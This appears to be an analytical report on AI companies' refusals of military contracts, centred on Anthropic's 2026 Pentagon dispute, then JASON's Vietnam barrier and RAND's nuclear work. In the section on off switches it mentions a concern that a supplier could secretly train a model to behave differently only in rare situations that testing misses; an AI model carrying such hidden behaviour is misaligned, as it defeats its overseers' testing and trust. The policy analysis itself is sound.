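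| Audit | Needs the integrator's agreement too | Needs cleared auditors and government consent | Only if the buyer opens its logs |
| Cloud access | Yes, if the developer runs the service, but a cutoff may hit every user of the integrator's product | Only if the developer runs the service there | No |
| Classifiers | Yes, but the integrator's prompts may hide the purpose of a request | Yes, but outside staff may not see the alerts | Only while the buyer leaves them on |
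| Model refusals | Mostly; the integrator's instructions can weaken them | Yes | Yes, unless the buyer retrains the model |
| Cleared staff on site | Only with access to the end users | Yes, if the government admits them | Only if the buyer admits them |

Model refusals last longest because they are part of the model. They are also imprecise, since a request to rank buildings by military importance may look the same in an exercise and in a war. A developer selling to the military will usually remove many refusals before delivery, and Claude Gov had fewer safeguards than the commercial version.

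Staff with security clearances could judge context that a classifier misses. But their access depends on the government, and secrecy rules may stop them from reporting a problem to the colleagues who could act on it.

### The danger of an off switch

The military objects that a commander cannot plan around a tool that a company might withdraw mid-operation. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk). The reported Starlink cutoff shows that the danger is real when the supplier runs the service, and a withdrawal would do the same damage even if the supplier meant well.

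Anthropic replied that this did not describe Claude. In an April court filing covered in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), it said that it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them. The government's lawyers then shifted from the fear that Anthropic could switch a model off to the fear that it could secretly train its own moral judgments into one before delivery. Testing would probably catch a model that refused common requests, but it might miss one that behaved differently only in rare situations. This worry is reasonable for any frontier model.

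Another reply is that a supplier can enforce limits without an off switch. A contract could forbid cutting off service during an operation, require months of notice before any withdrawal, and leave the logs with the government. An inspector general could then check a sample and report breaches to the supplier, which could respond by withholding its next model. Commanders would have the certainty they want. The supplier would have to trust a government auditor and would learn of a forbidden use only afterward, but it would still learn more than Anthropic could have learned from Maven.

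## What refusals by AI companies have changed

A developer that cannot see how the military uses its model may decide that refusing is the only limit it can enforce. Refusing keeps its product out of a use it objects to, but changes military practice only if other suppliers also refuse or the government changes its rules in response. Google left Project Maven in 2018, long enough ago to show how long such a refusal can last. Anthropic's refusal is less than a year old, and its effects so far appear mostly in rivals' contracts, court filings and draft laws.

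### Google's pledge, 2018 to 2025

When Google's work on Maven became widely known inside the company in 2018, roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Managers first defended the contract, then decided not to renew it. Google also published AI principles that year, pledging not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

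After Google left Maven, Palantir took over the work and built the targeting system that US forces later used against Iran, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. There seems to be no public evidence that the Pentagon slowed Maven or changed its safeguards because Google left.

Google's pledge lasted between six and seven years. OpenAI ended its ban on military use in January 2024 and Meta ended its own later that year, both before Google dropped its pledge. For a time, several leading developers kept their general-purpose models out of military work, although it is unclear whether OpenAI or Meta took its rule from Google. For most of those years the Pentagon was not buying such models, so the restrictions cost the companies little. Once it began to buy them, all three companies changed their rules within about 13 months. Google signed its $200 million agreement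 with the Pentagon five months after dropping the pledge.

### The 2026 agreement and the drone contest

In late April 2026 Google extended that work to classified networks and allowed the Pentagon to use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose." More than 600 employees had asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject the deal. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, later said around a thousand had signed. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military, and it kept the agreement.

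Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said the staff had less influence than in 2018 because layoffs had weakened tech workers generally and because, after Maven, the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. The DeepMind researcher added that many colleagues did not know about the contract. Unlike in 2018, Google's managers could also argue that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and could point to what happened to Anthropic when it refused. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have made it easier for Google to agree.

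Google did decline one military project that year. On February 11 it told the government that it was leaving a $100 million prize contest for technology that turns spoken commands into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. It cited a lack of resources, but internal records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that it withdrew after an ethics review. Google was evidently still somewhat reluctant to build weapons after deleting the pledge. But the withdrawal could hardly serve as an example to other companies, because Google had attributed it to a lack of resources and the ethics review became public only when the classified deal did.

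### The terms that rivals accepted

In February, Anthropic refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its competitors now name the same two as limits. OpenAI included both in the agreement it announced a day after the break, and strengthened the surveillance wording on March 2. In July it published principles under which its contracts also prohibit use for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That description is broader than the published weapons clause, which applies only where another rule already requires human control.

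Google's agreement has weaker wording. It states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control." Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee on surveillance and that Google's did not. On his reading, Google must remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses the government wants. He cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so unpublished clauses could undermine its assurances.

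A Google spokesperson described the two limits as a "private and public sector consensus" in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Google accepted none of Anthropic's terms but still felt it should endorse the idea behind them, which is some evidence of a norm. But the version everyone endorses has moved toward existing policy. "Appropriate" human oversight is close to the phrase in Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon gives up nothing by agreeing to it.

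The dispute has also made refusing riskier. Before 2026, a developer that asked for limits risked losing a contract. Now it also risks losing every customer that needs its product for defense work, because the D.C. Circuit's ruling could apply to other American suppliers, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

### Customers, staff and investors

The public reacted mainly against OpenAI. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and chief executive Sam Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI amended the deal on March 2, within days of announcing it, so public anger probably contributed to the change.

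That pressure did not last. Google signed looser terms less than two months later and attracted much less criticism, to the disappointment of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A jump in Claude downloads or ChatGPT uninstalls may show what consumers thought of two companies in a particular week, but it is weak evidence of whether they would still care when the next company signed. The response to Google suggests that many did not.

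Investors seem to have been willing to overlook the dispute. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, the most any company had raised in a stock market listing, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price that day (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The sale shows that a large developer can refuse the Pentagon and still raise money, but it cannot show whether the refusal helped or hurt, because buyers were paying for the whole business.

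### Allies in court

Anthropic gained support well beyond the AI industry. Outsiders filed 15 briefs in the D.C. Circuit case, according to Anthropic's rehearing petition (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On October 20, Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary, joined other former national-security officials and a group of Catholic theologians in urging the full court to take the case. According to Foretek (2026), they argued that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI and conforms to Catholic teaching.

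Anthropic's allies did not all want the same thing. A former defense secretary may worry that the government will drive good suppliers away, and a trade association such as CCIA may worry about what the ruling means for its members. Either can defend a company's right to set limits without sharing Anthropic's view of autonomous weapons. Their support makes it easier to present the designation as an abuse of power, but it has not yet won the case or put either of Anthropic's limits into a contract.

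### The Senate's draft rules

Congress has come closest to turning the dispute into binding rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a section on autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. The Republican majority accepted the section, which largely follows a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The section also includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly.

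The draft repeats the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It then gives that idea more content than the directive does:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its action and take manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.
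- The department must keep a central repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.
- No one may use AI or autonomy to make a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The records and the repository could matter most for checking safeguards, because inspectors could examine them after a strike. The supplier of a model inside Maven has nothing like them to examine. The draft would also write the directive's review of autonomous weapons into law. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that no statute imposes, so it could no longer waive the review. On June 5 Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, and Kelly's language would effectively override any attempt to remove people from lethal decisions, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

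The draft is still far from what Anthropic wanted. It largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, which may explain why Republicans could accept it. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well as launch. It also assigns realistic testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut by two-thirds.

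The draft is less specific about surveillance than several other Democratic proposals. Its source, the Coons-Reed bill, would bar the department from using AI for warrantless monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting of people reasonably believed to be in the United States (Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026)). Unlike OpenAI's amended contract, the sponsors' summary does not mention personal data bought from brokers. The word "warrantless" might cover such data, but a court could decide that the government needs no warrant for something it can buy. The bill would protect foreign visitors in the United States but not Americans abroad.

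### Whether the dispute caused the legislation

In their announcement, the sponsors linked the bill to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist" AI companies for requiring safeguards, and Coons criticized threats of "legal and economic punishment" against them (Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026)). Reed's statement in the same release discussed international norms and a coherent defense strategy but did not mention the dispute. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reported that the dispute had prompted the two senators to write the bill, and connected the bill to earlier proposals from Gillibrand and Senator Elissa Slotkin.

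The dates fit this account, although they leave room for other causes.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announces that he is designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| April | A coalition of faith leaders asks Congress to require meaningful human control of AI weapons |
| June 2 | Gillibrand introduces her bill |
| June 4 | Kelly introduces his bill |
| June 5 | Trump orders an update of Directive 3000.09 |
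| June 8 | Coons and Reed introduce their bill; Senator Adam Schiff introduces another |
| June 10 | The Senate committee finishes its draft |
| July 17 | Two House Democrats and a Republican introduce a bill on human control of autonomous weapons |

Trump's order cannot have prompted the bills introduced before it, unless the senators knew it was coming. The long gap after February suggests that the dispute alone was not enough to make Congress act quickly. In late April, Axios described Congress as far from passing any limits. The bills arrived together in early June because the committee was about to write its annual draft, which gave all senators with proposals the same deadline.

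The war with Iran gave lawmakers another reason to act, particularly after the missile strike on the school in Minab raised questions about AI in targeting. Many were also angry with the Pentagon over the war and the firing of senior officers. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees much of the defense bill as an effort to check the department's power. Some provisions predate all of these disputes. Members of both parties sought a ban on AI nuclear launch decisions in 2023, and the phrase about human judgment dates from the 2012 directive.

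The dispute probably affected the surveillance clause most. Directive 3000.09 deals with weapons, so a senator who wanted only to turn it into law would have had no obvious reason to add domestic monitoring. Anthropic had made surveillance one of its two conditions, and the sponsors named it in their announcement. Of the bill's provisions, the surveillance clause also has the wording that falls furthest short of rival proposals. Public attention may have gotten the subject into the bill without settling how strict the rule should be.

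None of this is law yet. The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The Senate has not begun debating its version, because a vote to do so failed on July 14, and by mid-November committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Even a provision in both versions may be dropped. In late November the House committee's chairman doubted that one such provision, on the military's right to repair its own equipment, would reach the final text (Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*). If Congress does not finish by January 3, 2027, the bills expire. But Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee, so he could put his text into the next bill.

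### Did refusal only change the supplier?

Critics of refusal can point out that the Pentagon found replacements each time. In 2018 Palantir took over from Google. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI supplied what Anthropic would not, and Google's terms were looser than those Anthropic had worked under. On this view, each refusal removed a company that cared about limits and left the work to others that cared less, much as Hirschman feared that public schools would suffer when their most demanding parents left.

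The objection fits Google better than Anthropic. Nothing public suggests that the Pentagon told Google in 2018 to give up its principles or leave, so the company could have tried to negotiate limits on Maven from inside. It would have had direct knowledge of the system and a skilled, vocal staff. No one can know whether it would have used that position well.

Anthropic no longer had the option, assumed in the objection, of supplying the Pentagon while keeping its two limits. The Pentagon had decided in January to require every AI supplier to allow "any lawful use," and in February it gave Anthropic a deadline to accept. If Anthropic had agreed, the Pentagon would have had one more supplier on permissive terms. Anthropic's engineers might still have given useful advice, but the limits, which the company had little means of enforcing, would have been lost whether it agreed or refused.

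Supporters of refusal reply, largely correctly, that it turned a private contract term into a public question. Until the dispute became public, the limits were in a usage policy that few people outside the company and the department had reason to read. After February, judges ruled on them, senators drafted laws on the same subjects, and competitors had to explain where they stood. OpenAI now says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. None of this would have happened if the developer had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

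But public attention does not always help the side that sought it. The June White House memorandum and the D.C. Circuit's ruling both favor the government, and both took effect while the Senate had yet to vote on its draft. Other governments do not seem to have changed course either. In November, the countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" rules on autonomous weapons by 2028, avoiding the word "negotiate" (Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*). The United States had proposed five more years of talks toward a nonbinding agreement. Many of the states pressing for a binding treaty wanted one long before Anthropic's dispute.

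The Pentagon's response also drew much of the attention to Anthropic's refusal. If the Pentagon had let the contract end and moved to another supplier, Anthropic would have had no designation to challenge in court, and senators would have had much less to object to. Google's withdrawal from the drone contest shows how little notice a quiet refusal attracts. A company that hopes to set a norm by refusing can publish its reasons, but it cannot count on the government to publicize the refusal by overreacting.

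## The JASON scientists and the Vietnam electronic barrier

Scientists who advise a defense ministry, unlike suppliers, have nothing left to withhold once they hand over a report. In 1966 the JASON scientists, a group of American physicists, proposed an electronic barrier in Vietnam, and the Pentagon adopted the idea within weeks. Many of them had hoped it would reduce the bombing, but the armed forces used it to support more bombing.

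JASON was a group of university scientists who advised the government on defense problems. It started around 1960, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to bring in a younger generation than the one that had worked on weapons in the Second World War. According to *Igloo White* (Correll, 2004), a founder's wife suggested the name because she thought the original one, Sunrise, sounded like a shaver.

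Deitchman's *An Insider's Account* describes how JASON worked. He was at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a Pentagon-contracted research center that gave the group administrative and technical support. The Pentagon's research agency set aside money for the group each year. Officials briefed members on current problems during the academic year, and the members chose which ones to study for about six weeks in the summer. Deitchman never knew the Pentagon to turn down a topic. Members kept their university jobs, so they could disagree with the Pentagon without risking their livelihoods, though they needed its briefings and secret data.

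### The study of the bombing

By the spring of 1966, the United States had been bombing North Vietnam for a year in the Rolling Thunder campaign. Deitchman recalls that JASON members were troubled by bombing that seemed endless and wanted to help find a way out. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and former science adviser to President Eisenhower, asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara whether he would welcome a study, and McNamara said yes. That summer 47 members and 20 IDA analysts worked on it, mostly in an empty dormitory in Santa Barbara, California.

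McNamara passed on the main findings that October in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. As of July 1966, the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. The scientists explained that North Vietnam was neither the source of the supplies nor the bottleneck on their route. Most of the aid came from the Soviet Union and China, and its growth had more than made up for the damage. They concluded that closing the port of Haiphong and destroying the railroads and power plants would make the war costlier for North Vietnam but would not change their overall assessment.

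The words "current level" left open the possibility that bombing limited how far North Vietnam could expand the war. The scientists thought some limit was conceivable but found no basis for saying what it was. Staff of the Joint Chiefs argued that the war was a single conflict and that the air campaign was "directly and decisively" related to success in the South. This claim is hard to test because it depends on how much stronger the enemy would have been without the bombing.

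John McNaughton, McNamara's assistant secretary for international security affairs, was unhappy that the data on enemy losses and infiltration were too uncertain to show whether he had a winning strategy. Deitchman remembers that McNaughton saw this as a failure of the study, not as a reason to rethink the strategy.

### The barrier

The idea of a barrier predated the study. In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon part-time, suggested to McNaughton a 160-mile line of minefields, barbed wire and strong points across Vietnam and Laos. If it cut off the flow of men and supplies, the United States could stop bombing the North. The Joint Chiefs replied that clearing and securing the ground would take six or seven divisions and that the barrier could take four years to finish. McNamara asked the scientists whether the idea was feasible.

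In *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (1966), Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues proposed a version of the barrier that relied on aircraft instead of troop divisions. Four of the nine main authors, including Murray Gell-Mann, later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The group chose not to invent new technology and looked for equipment that could be working within about a year.

The barrier would have two parts. In a zone of about 100 by 20 kilometers, aircraft would keep scattering small mines to stop people on foot. They might also drop "button bomblets", aspirin-sized charges that would make a noise underfoot loud enough for sensors to detect. In a second zone in Laos, of about 100 by 40 kilometers, acoustic sensors placed every mile or so along the roads would detect trucks. Patrol planes would monitor the sensors day and night and call in strikes with cluster bombs. Each month the system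 would use about 20 million mines, 10,000 cluster bombs and 500 strike sorties. Running it would cost about $800 million a year, not counting the aircraft.

The JASON scientists expected North Vietnam to find countermeasures to the first version of the barrier within months, and they foresaw a continuing "battle of the barrier" in which each side kept adapting. Deitchman says that they told McNamara the chance of success was about one in twenty, and that McNamara liked the idea enough to try it anyway. Deitchman was writing almost 40 years later and warned readers about his memory.

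The report presented the barrier as a better use of American air power, but it did not recommend ending the bombing of the North. The barrier depended on continuous bombing in Laos, and it could replace Rolling Thunder only if officials decided that it should.

### From approval to Igloo White

McNamara received the reports at the end of August 1966 and, without waiting for the Joint Chiefs' assessment, put an Army general, Alfred Starbird, in charge of building the barrier on September 15. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, accepted the project but worried that its funding would come at the expense of other activities, according to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war. So from the start, the military treated the barrier as an addition to its other activities.

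In his October memorandum McNamara recommended building the barrier for about $1 billion and holding the bombing of the North at its existing level, about 12,000 attack sorties a month. He suggested considering a bombing halt only later, in connection with secret peace moves. In November he told the Joint Chiefs that President Johnson had ordered the air war stabilized, and he argued to Johnson that the barrier was an alternative to more bombing. The restraint lasted a little over three months. In February 1967 Johnson approved the mining of North Vietnam's waterways and an attack on its main steelworks. In April, before Starbird's task force had finished the barrier, American aircraft hit Haiphong's power plants and two airfields for the first time.

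The project had plenty of money. Correll repeats one member's joke that the Army would have delivered 10,000 chocolate cream pies by noon the next day if the project had asked. But the Marines, who had to build the section in South Vietnam, disagreed with the concept and could not easily spare the troops. In January 1968 the military took the sensors meant for that section to defend Khe Sanh, a Marine base under siege, where the sensors tracked the attackers well. Work on the ground barrier never resumed, and the Pentagon formally canceled it in 1969. The part in Laos continued under the name Igloo White.

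### How Igloo White worked

Navy and Air Force planes dropped most of the roughly 20,000 sensors. Some were acoustic sensors adapted from the buoys the Navy used to listen for submarines. They hung in the trees by their parachutes or stuck in the ground. The most common type detected vibrations from trucks and people. Analysts had to distinguish these signals from false alarms caused by wind, thunder and especially frogs. Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings of five or six so that at least three would work, and replaced them when the batteries ran down after a few weeks.

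The signals were too weak to reach the ground station directly, so aircraft circled over the trail around the clock and relayed them. At first these were large planes with crews of 17 or 18. The Air Force later switched to a small single-engine plane with one pilot, which was cheaper and put fewer people at risk.

The relay planes sent the signals to a center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where about 400 Air Force personnel worked. Two IBM computers stored maps of the trail and the exact position of each sensor. As a convoy set off one sensor after another, analysts could work out its speed and direction and predict where it would be. An airborne command center then directed aircraft to the spot, sometimes within five minutes. Because nobody had seen the trucks, the crews used weapons that covered a whole area.

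In *The Closed World* (1996), Paul Edwards, a historian of computing, put the cost of Igloo White at close to $1 billion a year. McNamara had given Johnson that figure for the entire barrier.

The Air Force headquarters in Saigon ruled that the system would "augment, not replace" its other efforts to cut the trail. Johnson ended Rolling Thunder in November 1968 to encourage peace talks, and the military moved its main bombing effort to the trail in Laos, where the sensors helped it find targets. In 1972 the military resumed bombing the North as well.

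### Counting trucks

The Air Force reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged on the trail in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 the next year and 20,000 the year after that. It did not publish how many the sensors had helped find. Its most effective truck-killer, the AC-130 gunship, found most of its targets with its own equipment.

Other agencies doubted the totals. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75%, which would cut the last figure to about 5,000. Senate staff noted in 1971 that the latest annual total was much larger than the number of trucks the US embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. Correll, a former editor of the Air Force Association's magazine, thinks the critics went too far. He cites the Air Force historian Eduard Mark, who found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam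 imported. This match makes the claims plausible but does not confirm them. The count also included damaged trucks, so the same truck could be counted twice.

Even an accurate count would not have shown whether the supplies got through. The North Vietnamese destroyed some sensors and fooled others by driving animals up the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees. They also kept building new roads, including some the Americans did not know about. In 1972 their tanks appeared in South Vietnam after traveling the whole trail undetected.

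### The study of nuclear weapons

Four JASON members also examined whether the United States should use small nuclear weapons in the war. The Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today* traces their study to a remark that the physicist Freeman Dyson overheard in spring 1966. A senior Pentagon official had said it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time" to keep the other side guessing. Deitchman remembered similar talk of using nuclear weapons to close the mountain passes on the supply route, which ordinary bombs had failed to block.

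In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues asked what the military consequences of using the weapons would be, a question officers would find harder to dismiss than a moral one. They concluded that using them "would offer the U.S. no military advantage commensurate with its political cost", as quoted in Kucia's *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*. Dyson said in an interview covered by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that the main point was that the United States offered its adversaries much better nuclear targets than they offered it. The study's appendix gave the harbor at Da Nang and a helicopter park at An Khe as examples. They also expected the political effects to be "uniformly bad" and possibly catastrophic, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*.

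It is doubtful whether the study had any effect. When Deitchman returned to the Pentagon that fall, he heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons and inferred that McNamara had stopped it. But he could not remember the subject coming up when the scientists met McNamara, who asked mainly about the barrier. Hal Lewis, who chaired JASON at the time, called the nuclear study "no big deal". The idea came up again in February 1968, when General Wheeler asked for planners to look at nuclear options for relieving Khe Sanh.

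The United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but it had not used them in Korea either. No public document seems to show that the study changed an official's mind. Unlike the civilian strategists who worked on nuclear safeguards, the four scientists had no device or procedure for the military to adopt. They only argued against using the weapons, so any influence they had would be hard to document.

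### Protests and regrets

Few people outside the government had heard of JASON until newspapers published the Pentagon Papers in 1971. Antiwar protesters then held its members responsible for the barrier. In April 1972 they occupied the physics building at Columbia University, where several members taught, and in June demonstrators in Paris kept Gell-Mann from giving a lecture. The nuclear study made the group look worse, because the public knew its title but not its argument. A scientist who helped write it said in a commentary for the Nautilus Institute that people had imagined a more sinister role for JASON than it had, and that he could not explain while the study remained classified.

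He also said that some members saw the war as a military problem they could help with, some saw it as a nasty business best ended by winning, and others wanted nothing to do with it. Those who stayed risked falling into the effectiveness trap that Thomson described among officials. Kistiakowsky, who had arranged the study with McNamara, stopped advising the Pentagon in early 1968 to protest the war. Sarah Bridger's *Scientists at War* (2015) covers such choices by Kistiakowsky and other scientists.

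The physicist Marvin Goldberger, a founder of JASON, told Ann Finkbeiner for *The Jasons* (2006) that the group should have refused to help McNamara. Dyson said a separate group on the East Coast had done the barrier work. However, the barrier report carries JASON's name and lists Gell-Mann as an author and Goldberger as a contributor. Deitchman had fewer regrets and credited the sensors with helping to end the siege of Khe Sanh.

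### How much influence JASON had

The barrier study changed both policy and practice, leading the armed forces to build and run an expensive system that their senior commanders in the Pacific had opposed. The bombing study's influence is less clear. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972) quotes the Pentagon's historians, who thought the study had a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on McNamara. But the scientists said they had "merely sharpened" what the intelligence agencies were already reporting. In March 1966 the CIA had written that air attacks almost certainly could not meaningfully reduce the flow of men and essential supplies to the South.

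*RIPPLE SALVO… #203… ROLLING THUNDER GETS A…. D+…*, a former naval officer's post on the blog Rolling Thunder Remembered, argues that McNamara had settled on a barrier by March 1966 and used the scientists to sell it. The author worked on Pentagon studies written to order, but he offers no document showing that this was one. Fisher's letter does show that the idea came before the scientists' design. But McNamara needed an answer to the Joint Chiefs' estimate of six or seven divisions, and the design gave him one. The scientists probably had more influence on what kind of barrier he built than on whether he wanted one.

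Igloo White lasted until 1972, four years after McNamara left office. The limit on bombing the North, which mattered more to many of the scientists, did not last through his tenure. Outsiders can check much of this only because of a leak, declassification and a long Freedom of Information Act fight over the nuclear study, which became public in 2003.

The scientists do not seem to have asked for anything in return for the barrier, such as a commitment to cut the bombing. They could have tried before they delivered the report, when McNamara was looking for an alternative and few others could have given him a credible one. Afterward they could stop helping, as Kistiakowsky did, but they could not take the barrier back, much as Anthropic could not take back the copies of Claude already on Pentagon networks.

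## RAND's civilian strategists and nuclear arms control

The JASON scientists studied defense problems mainly in the summer, while analysts at the RAND Corporation did so all year. One RAND group spent five years studying how to protect American bombers from a surprise attack. RAND's strategists influenced how the United States guarded its nuclear weapons and what it wanted from arms control. They also helped the armed forces think about how to fight a nuclear war.

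### An independent center with one main client

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, feared that scientists would return to universities and industry after the war. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, he had $30 million left in his research budget and pledged $10 million of it to Douglas Aircraft, which agreed to house a group of civilian researchers. The money would last several years, so they did not have to show quick results. In 1948 the group left Douglas and became a nonprofit corporation, still working under an Air Force contract.

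RAND's analysts had access to military secrets but took no direct orders from officers and had no weapons to sell. General Curtis LeMay, who supervised RAND for the Air Force in its early years, joked that its name, short for "research and development", should have stood for "Research and No Development."

RAND's analysts had limited freedom, since the Air Force posed many of their questions and LeMay had to approve the new divisions for economics and social science. Vick and Ashby's *Winning the Battle of the Airfields* (2021), a RAND report on RAND's own history, describes the organization as "not entirely bound" by its sponsors, which seems fair. Analysts could tell the Air Force that it was protecting its bombers badly, because fixing this would keep the bombers useful. It would have been harder to say that the country needed fewer bombers, and the analysts who studied the bases took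 no position on the size of the force.

### Bombers that could survive an attack

Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician by training, led the work on bases, which began in 1951 with questions from Air Force headquarters. Bombers stationed overseas were closer to their targets, but Soviet aircraft could also reach them more easily. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) compared the costs of longer flights, supplies and losses on the ground. They favored keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly for refueling.

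The second phase dealt with bases at home. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) concluded that a well-planned surprise attack could prevent sizable retaliation, even if the Soviet Union had weaker forces than American intelligence estimated. The analysts reasoned that a large but unprotected force would invite attack, because the enemy could win only by striking first. If enough bombers could survive and retaliate, the enemy would gain much less by going first. The number of bombers left after an attack therefore mattered more than matching the Soviet Union's number beforehand.

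The analysts recommended about fifty measures, including more warning, faster takeoffs, spare airfields and shelters. They estimated the cost at about 5% of planned spending on Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the nuclear bombers, and its defenses.

SAC changed its practice in the direction RAND's analysts wanted. Stevens (2001) recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that by the late 1950s SAC kept some bombers fueled, armed and on alert around the clock. Stevens was an engineer at Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. But the Air Force had not simply followed the first study's recommendations. In 1956, three years after finishing that study, RAND complained that there were plans to fix most of the weaknesses but "not enough" in any category.

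The Air Force would probably have moved toward protected forces anyway. Some of its own analysts had also found that SAC was vulnerable, and the Soviet Union was building bombers and missiles that would have made the problem hard to ignore. The Navy's missile submarines, which began patrols in 1960, were harder to find than any airfield and did not depend on RAND's plan. Vick and Ashby say RAND sometimes identified threats to air bases well before others acknowledged them. This is RAND's assessment of its own work, but the dates of the base studies support it. Wohlstetter's team most likely made the Air Force act sooner and gave it a better way to judge whether its forces could deter an attack.

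The alert also created a new danger. According to Stevens, the arrangement of the bombs on these aircraft was a safety concern, and nobody had told the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for building the weapons.

### Iklé and the coded locks

Fred Iklé, a social scientist at RAND, studied what might happen if a weapon went off by accident or if someone fired one without permission. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), he proposed locks on the weapons and more use of sensors that would prevent a warhead from firing outside the conditions of real use.

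The United States later fitted many weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working without the right code. In an account reposted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), Iklé said he had recommended these locks and a rule that two people always be in charge of critical controls. RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon, and he remembered LeMay ordering the military to carry out every recommendation.

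Stevens gives a different history of the locks that does not mention Iklé. Sandia was already working on sensors that could tell from a missile's motion whether it was really in flight. Soldiers place a demolition charge by hand, so it has no such distinctive motion to detect. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, invented a switch that closed only after receiving a particular series of electrical pulses. In 1960 two of his colleagues described the work to Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

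That December, Agnew went to Europe with members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. They were troubled by how loosely the United States controlled nuclear weapons assigned to allied forces, and Agnew realized that Sandia's switch might help. Three official studies followed in 1961. Some officials thought guards and procedures were enough, and the military insisted on changing the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link. According to a briefing reposted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, the Joint Chiefs were satisfied with existing controls and suspicious of anything that might bypass the chain of command.

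In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), issued that June, President Kennedy committed the government to buying the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American forces. He cited a memorandum by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Congress's concern, Sandia's prototype and Kennedy's order explain the locks better than Iklé's study does. Iklé may have made officials more receptive to the idea, but no public document seems to show it. Stevens had his own reasons to credit Sandia, but the dates and the presidential order support his version.

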